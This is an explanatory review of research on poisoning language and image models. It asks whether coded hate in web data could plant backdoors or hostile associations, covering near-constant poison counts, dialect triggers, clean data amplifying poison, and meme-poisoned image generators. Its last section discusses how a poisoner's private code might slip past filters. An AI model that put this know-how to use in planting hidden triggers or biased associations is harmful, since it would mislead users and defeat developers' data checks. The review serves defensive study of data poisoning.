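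Models almost certainly learn hate codes from coded posts in their training data. GPT-3 could explain some dogwhistles when Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted it to, and it can only have learned them from its training data. Coded posts could plausibly also shift a model's associations, because they connect a group with conspiracies or crimes just as openly hateful posts do. A backdoor could even arise without anyone planning it. If a code appears almost only in hateful posts, a model trained to predict the next word will tend to continue a text containing the code with more hate.

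No one seems to have published an experiment that adds coded hate to a language model's pretraining data and measures the result. The closest evidence comes from experiments with gibberish, car brands, lists of numbers and openly hateful text.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers then gave each model the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured how garbled the continuation was.

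The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on far more text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage.

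Adding 250 hateful documents to the training data would not necessarily make a model hateful. The trigger presumably appeared almost nowhere else, so nearly all the model could learn about it came from the poisoned documents. But if a million other documents mention an ethnic group, 250 hateful ones make up only about 0.025% of the documents that mention it. A rare code is more like the trigger, because few other documents contain it.

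Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler change in behaviour than producing gibberish. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. When the researchers then continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples.

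They did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but they cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors did, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The figure of 250 also depends on the kind of document. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word web comment has about 50. The estimate that poisoning a model through comments would take 190,000 attempts does not account for this difference, so it may be much too low. Having a language model rewrite the data before training also removes most of this poison. In tests reported in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, similar garbled text survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents.

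### Shifting a preference

In the same paper, Graf and colleagues also describe experiments on associations. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to two statements that differed only in which company they favoured. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

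When planted passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model scored 71.5%, 19 points higher than a clean model of the same size (52.5%). After post-training on chat and safety examples, the difference was 2.6 points.

The table gives some of the results. The token counts are approximate and follow from the size of each model's training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of planted tokens | Number of planted tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
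|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before post-training, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share of the training data does. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although their share of its training data was only a tenth as large. This fits what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

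A poisoner who relies on 50-token comments would need about 10,000 of them in the final data to reach 520,000 tokens. At the paper's inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would take roughly 8 million attempts.

After post-training, little of the shift was left in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. A hundred times as much poison made no clear difference to the largest model after post-training. The test used only 20 pairs of statements for each pair of companies, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. When the planted passages had no labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

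The 19-point and 2.6-point figures are both poor estimates for hateful associations. The planted passages named both companies and stated the preference outright, whereas a coded post hides its target, so the model first has to learn who the target is. The clean models also had almost no preference between the companies, but the web already contains so much hostile and friendly text about ethnic and religious groups that a few thousand more posts may change little.

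Post-training might make a hateful shift even harder to see in a model's answers than a preference for Citroën, because developers train assistants not to disparage ethnic groups, while few would care which car brand a model prefers. But post-training may suppress an association without removing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this happens with toxic language, and that further training can easily bring the language back. A hidden association might still affect a task with no obvious link to hate, such as ranking job applications, though Graf and colleagues did not test any such task.

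About two thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting, but this result has the same limitation. A rewriting model might soften a hostile claim about a group, or replace a code word with a synonym that has no second meaning.

### Experiments on attitudes to groups

Some studies test material closer to hate speech, but they use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts written in African American Vernacular English with replies that expressed racist stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two small Llama models.

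When the pairs made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples in the smaller set, the smaller model's replies to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic. Its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. This is a backdoor triggered by a dialect that millions of people write in, so the people it harms could set it off without knowing it exists. The planted replies were openly racist, though, so a hate filter would have a fair chance of catching them.

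Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used training examples that contained no hate in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and all the examples passed moderation. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it thought about a particular group. A judge model found extreme content in 28% of the answers and in none of the original GPT-4.1's. With fine-tuning on answers about a conservative persona's taste in music, the figure was 51%.

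The researchers argue that the model infers an ideological identity from the examples and applies it to other subjects. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme in both directions on prompts designed to draw out extreme views. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones. Some of the change may therefore be a general loss of caution.

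If 200 polite answers about taxes can have this effect, coded posts might have a stronger one, because a hate code is much stronger evidence of the writer's views than an opinion on taxes. But those 200 examples were the whole fine-tuning set, and the model was trained on each one four times. In pretraining, the same examples would be mixed in with billions of documents by writers of every political view.

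*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments with backdoors that bias a model's output. It assumes the attacker controls the whole training process, so its results don't show what someone could achieve by posting on the web.

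### When clean data strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poison, though developers might expect it to dilute the poison. Clean data does seem to have had a diluting effect when Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

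Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each one contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name), so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

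$L$ is the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of about 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

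The number lists only work if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start out identical, but a second experiment didn't have this requirement. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from the 1830s. When Michael then asked unrelated questions, the model answered like a person from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

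Filtered web data could contain a similar contrast. If a filter removes the open hate from a forum but keeps the coded posts and the harmless ones, the remaining posts share a style and topics and differ mainly in the code. The model might then learn to be hostile only when the code appears, and a test without the code would not reveal the hostility.

This is speculative, because Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and some of their results suggest the effect would be weaker there. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely, and the model produced no German at all when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. When poisoned examples became very rare, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poison in a web-scale dataset would normally be much rarer than in these experiments.

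The finding is more immediately useful for checking data. A developer who trains a small model on a suspicious batch of pages and sees no bad behaviour can't conclude that the batch is safe, because the pages may still have an effect when mixed with others.

### Image generators

In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues presented a tool that makes barely visible changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to draw the wrong thing for a given word. They intended it to help artists deter developers from using their work without permission. Fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, because even a huge dataset has relatively few images for any one concept.

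Unlike Nightshade, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used hateful images as poison. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on variants of four memes from 4chan, including Pepe the Frog and the Happy Merchant, captioned "a photo of a cat". With 20 images of any of the four memes, requests for a cat produced pictures that closely resembled that meme. In some cases, five images were enough.

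This experiment comes closest to directly testing whether evasive imagery can poison a model. Safety tools often miss such memes. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker did not flag Pepe, and a classifier that was right more than 90% of the time on unsafe images in general was right only 44% of the time on hateful memes. But Wu and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and repeated the images 40 times, so the result doesn't mean that 20 pictures on the web could have the same effect. A filter such as CLIP would also probably discard an antisemitic caricature captioned as a cat, because the caption doesn't match the image.

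Prompts for a dog, a truck or an aeroplane also produced images resembling the meme, most strongly for concepts that the generator treats as similar to a cat. Adding one ordinary photograph of a dog to the training set largely corrected these results, but the prompt for a cat remained poisoned. As in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data made the bad behaviour more specific to its trigger, which would also make it harder to notice.

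The spread also matters for leakage, because a generator that learns a hateful version of a popular cartoon might reproduce some of that version's features when someone asks for the harmless original.

### What a model loses when hate is filtered out

One useful effect of leaked hate is that a model trained on it is better at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Some filters used Perspective's toxicity scores, at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. The strictest removed 39% of the documents in C4.

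Models trained on heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The model that identified it best on every test set was trained on data from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic pages. All the models had extra training on labelled examples before this test, but that did not make up for what the filter had removed.

The loss doesn't seem to come from having less data, because a quality filter that removed more than half of the documents improved the models' ability to identify toxicity. The filter also made the models generate more toxic text, which is a problem for developers, since nearly all of them filter for quality.

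The losses may be modest. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of another dataset, toxicity identification fell by about 1.3% and toxic generation by about 6%. None of the tests asked the models to explain codes. The loss there could be larger, because an explanation of a code may appear on only a few pages.

Filters can easily remove pages that explain hate codes. An article about the triple parentheses is likely to quote the abuse that came with them, so a filter for openly hateful language may remove the article but keep a polite forum post that uses the code. Suppose 100 pages explain a code and 900 use it. If the filter removes half of the explanations but only a tenth of the uses, the share of pages that explain the code falls from 10% to about 6%. A model trained on the remaining pages has many examples of the code in use but fewer explanations of it, so it may repeat the code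 without warning readers what it means.

Li and colleagues deliberately added hateful text to training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, from none up to 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. They also generated more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them.

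The table compares models trained without 4chan text to models trained with 10% 4chan text, the best proportion in most of these tests. The scores come from Toxigen, a collection of prompts about 13 demographic groups. They run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Method for reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
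| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a "toxic" direction as it generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. The 4chan text helped very little when the model was fine-tuned on good examples instead, so the benefit depends a lot on the method used to reduce toxicity.

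These results are hard to apply to coded hate because the toxicity scores come from Perspective, which tends to score dogwhistles low. 4chan is full of codes, and a model that had learned to express the same hostility in code would look less toxic on this measure. Li and colleagues didn't check for that. Their results are good evidence that exposure to hate helps a model detect it, but weaker evidence that a developer can safely remove the hate afterwards.

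Developers could also keep some hateful pages and label them. Li and colleagues compared their approach with an existing method that adds a sentence before each training text labelling it as toxic or non-toxic, then prompts the trained model with the "non-toxic" label. The existing method reduced the Toxigen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but hardly changed the score on another set of prompts. The labels again came from Perspective, so coded posts would often get the wrong one. A simpler step would be to exempt the reference pages of organisations such as ADL from the hate filter, which would keep many explanations of the codes while letting in very little hate.

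### Could a poisoner use a private code?

A poisoner who writes only for a model can invent a private code, because they don't have to balance being understood by human readers against being detected. But some of the planted documents must connect the code with its target, and a filter may catch those. If a poisoner planted 1,000 documents, 200 of which made the connection, and the filter caught 90% of those 200, the model would have 20 documents to learn the meaning from and up to 800 that used the code without explaining it.

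This is an argument rather than a finding, and it has weak points. The connection between the code and the group needn't appear on any single page. Graham and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer facts that no single training document states, so a filter that judges pages one at a time might miss the connection. The poisoner could also write the connecting text politely enough to get past the filter, but then the code adds little, because the same text could name the group instead.

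A trigger also doesn't need a meaning. Souly and colleagues used a meaningless one, and the models still learned what followed it. But in a hateful backdoor, the text that follows the trigger has to be hateful, so a filter has something to catch. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used are an exception, since nothing in them revealed the German. To copy that method, a poisoner would need the model that the developer is about to train, which someone posting text for a future crawl doesn't have.

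The poisoner has a larger problem after training, because a private code has an effect only when it appears in a prompt, and nobody else has a reason to type it. To reach other people, the poisoner would have to spread the code, which would give researchers a chance to notice and list it. A code that a real forum already uses is probably the greater concern for a developer, since people will type it into prompts and years of posts have connected it with its target.
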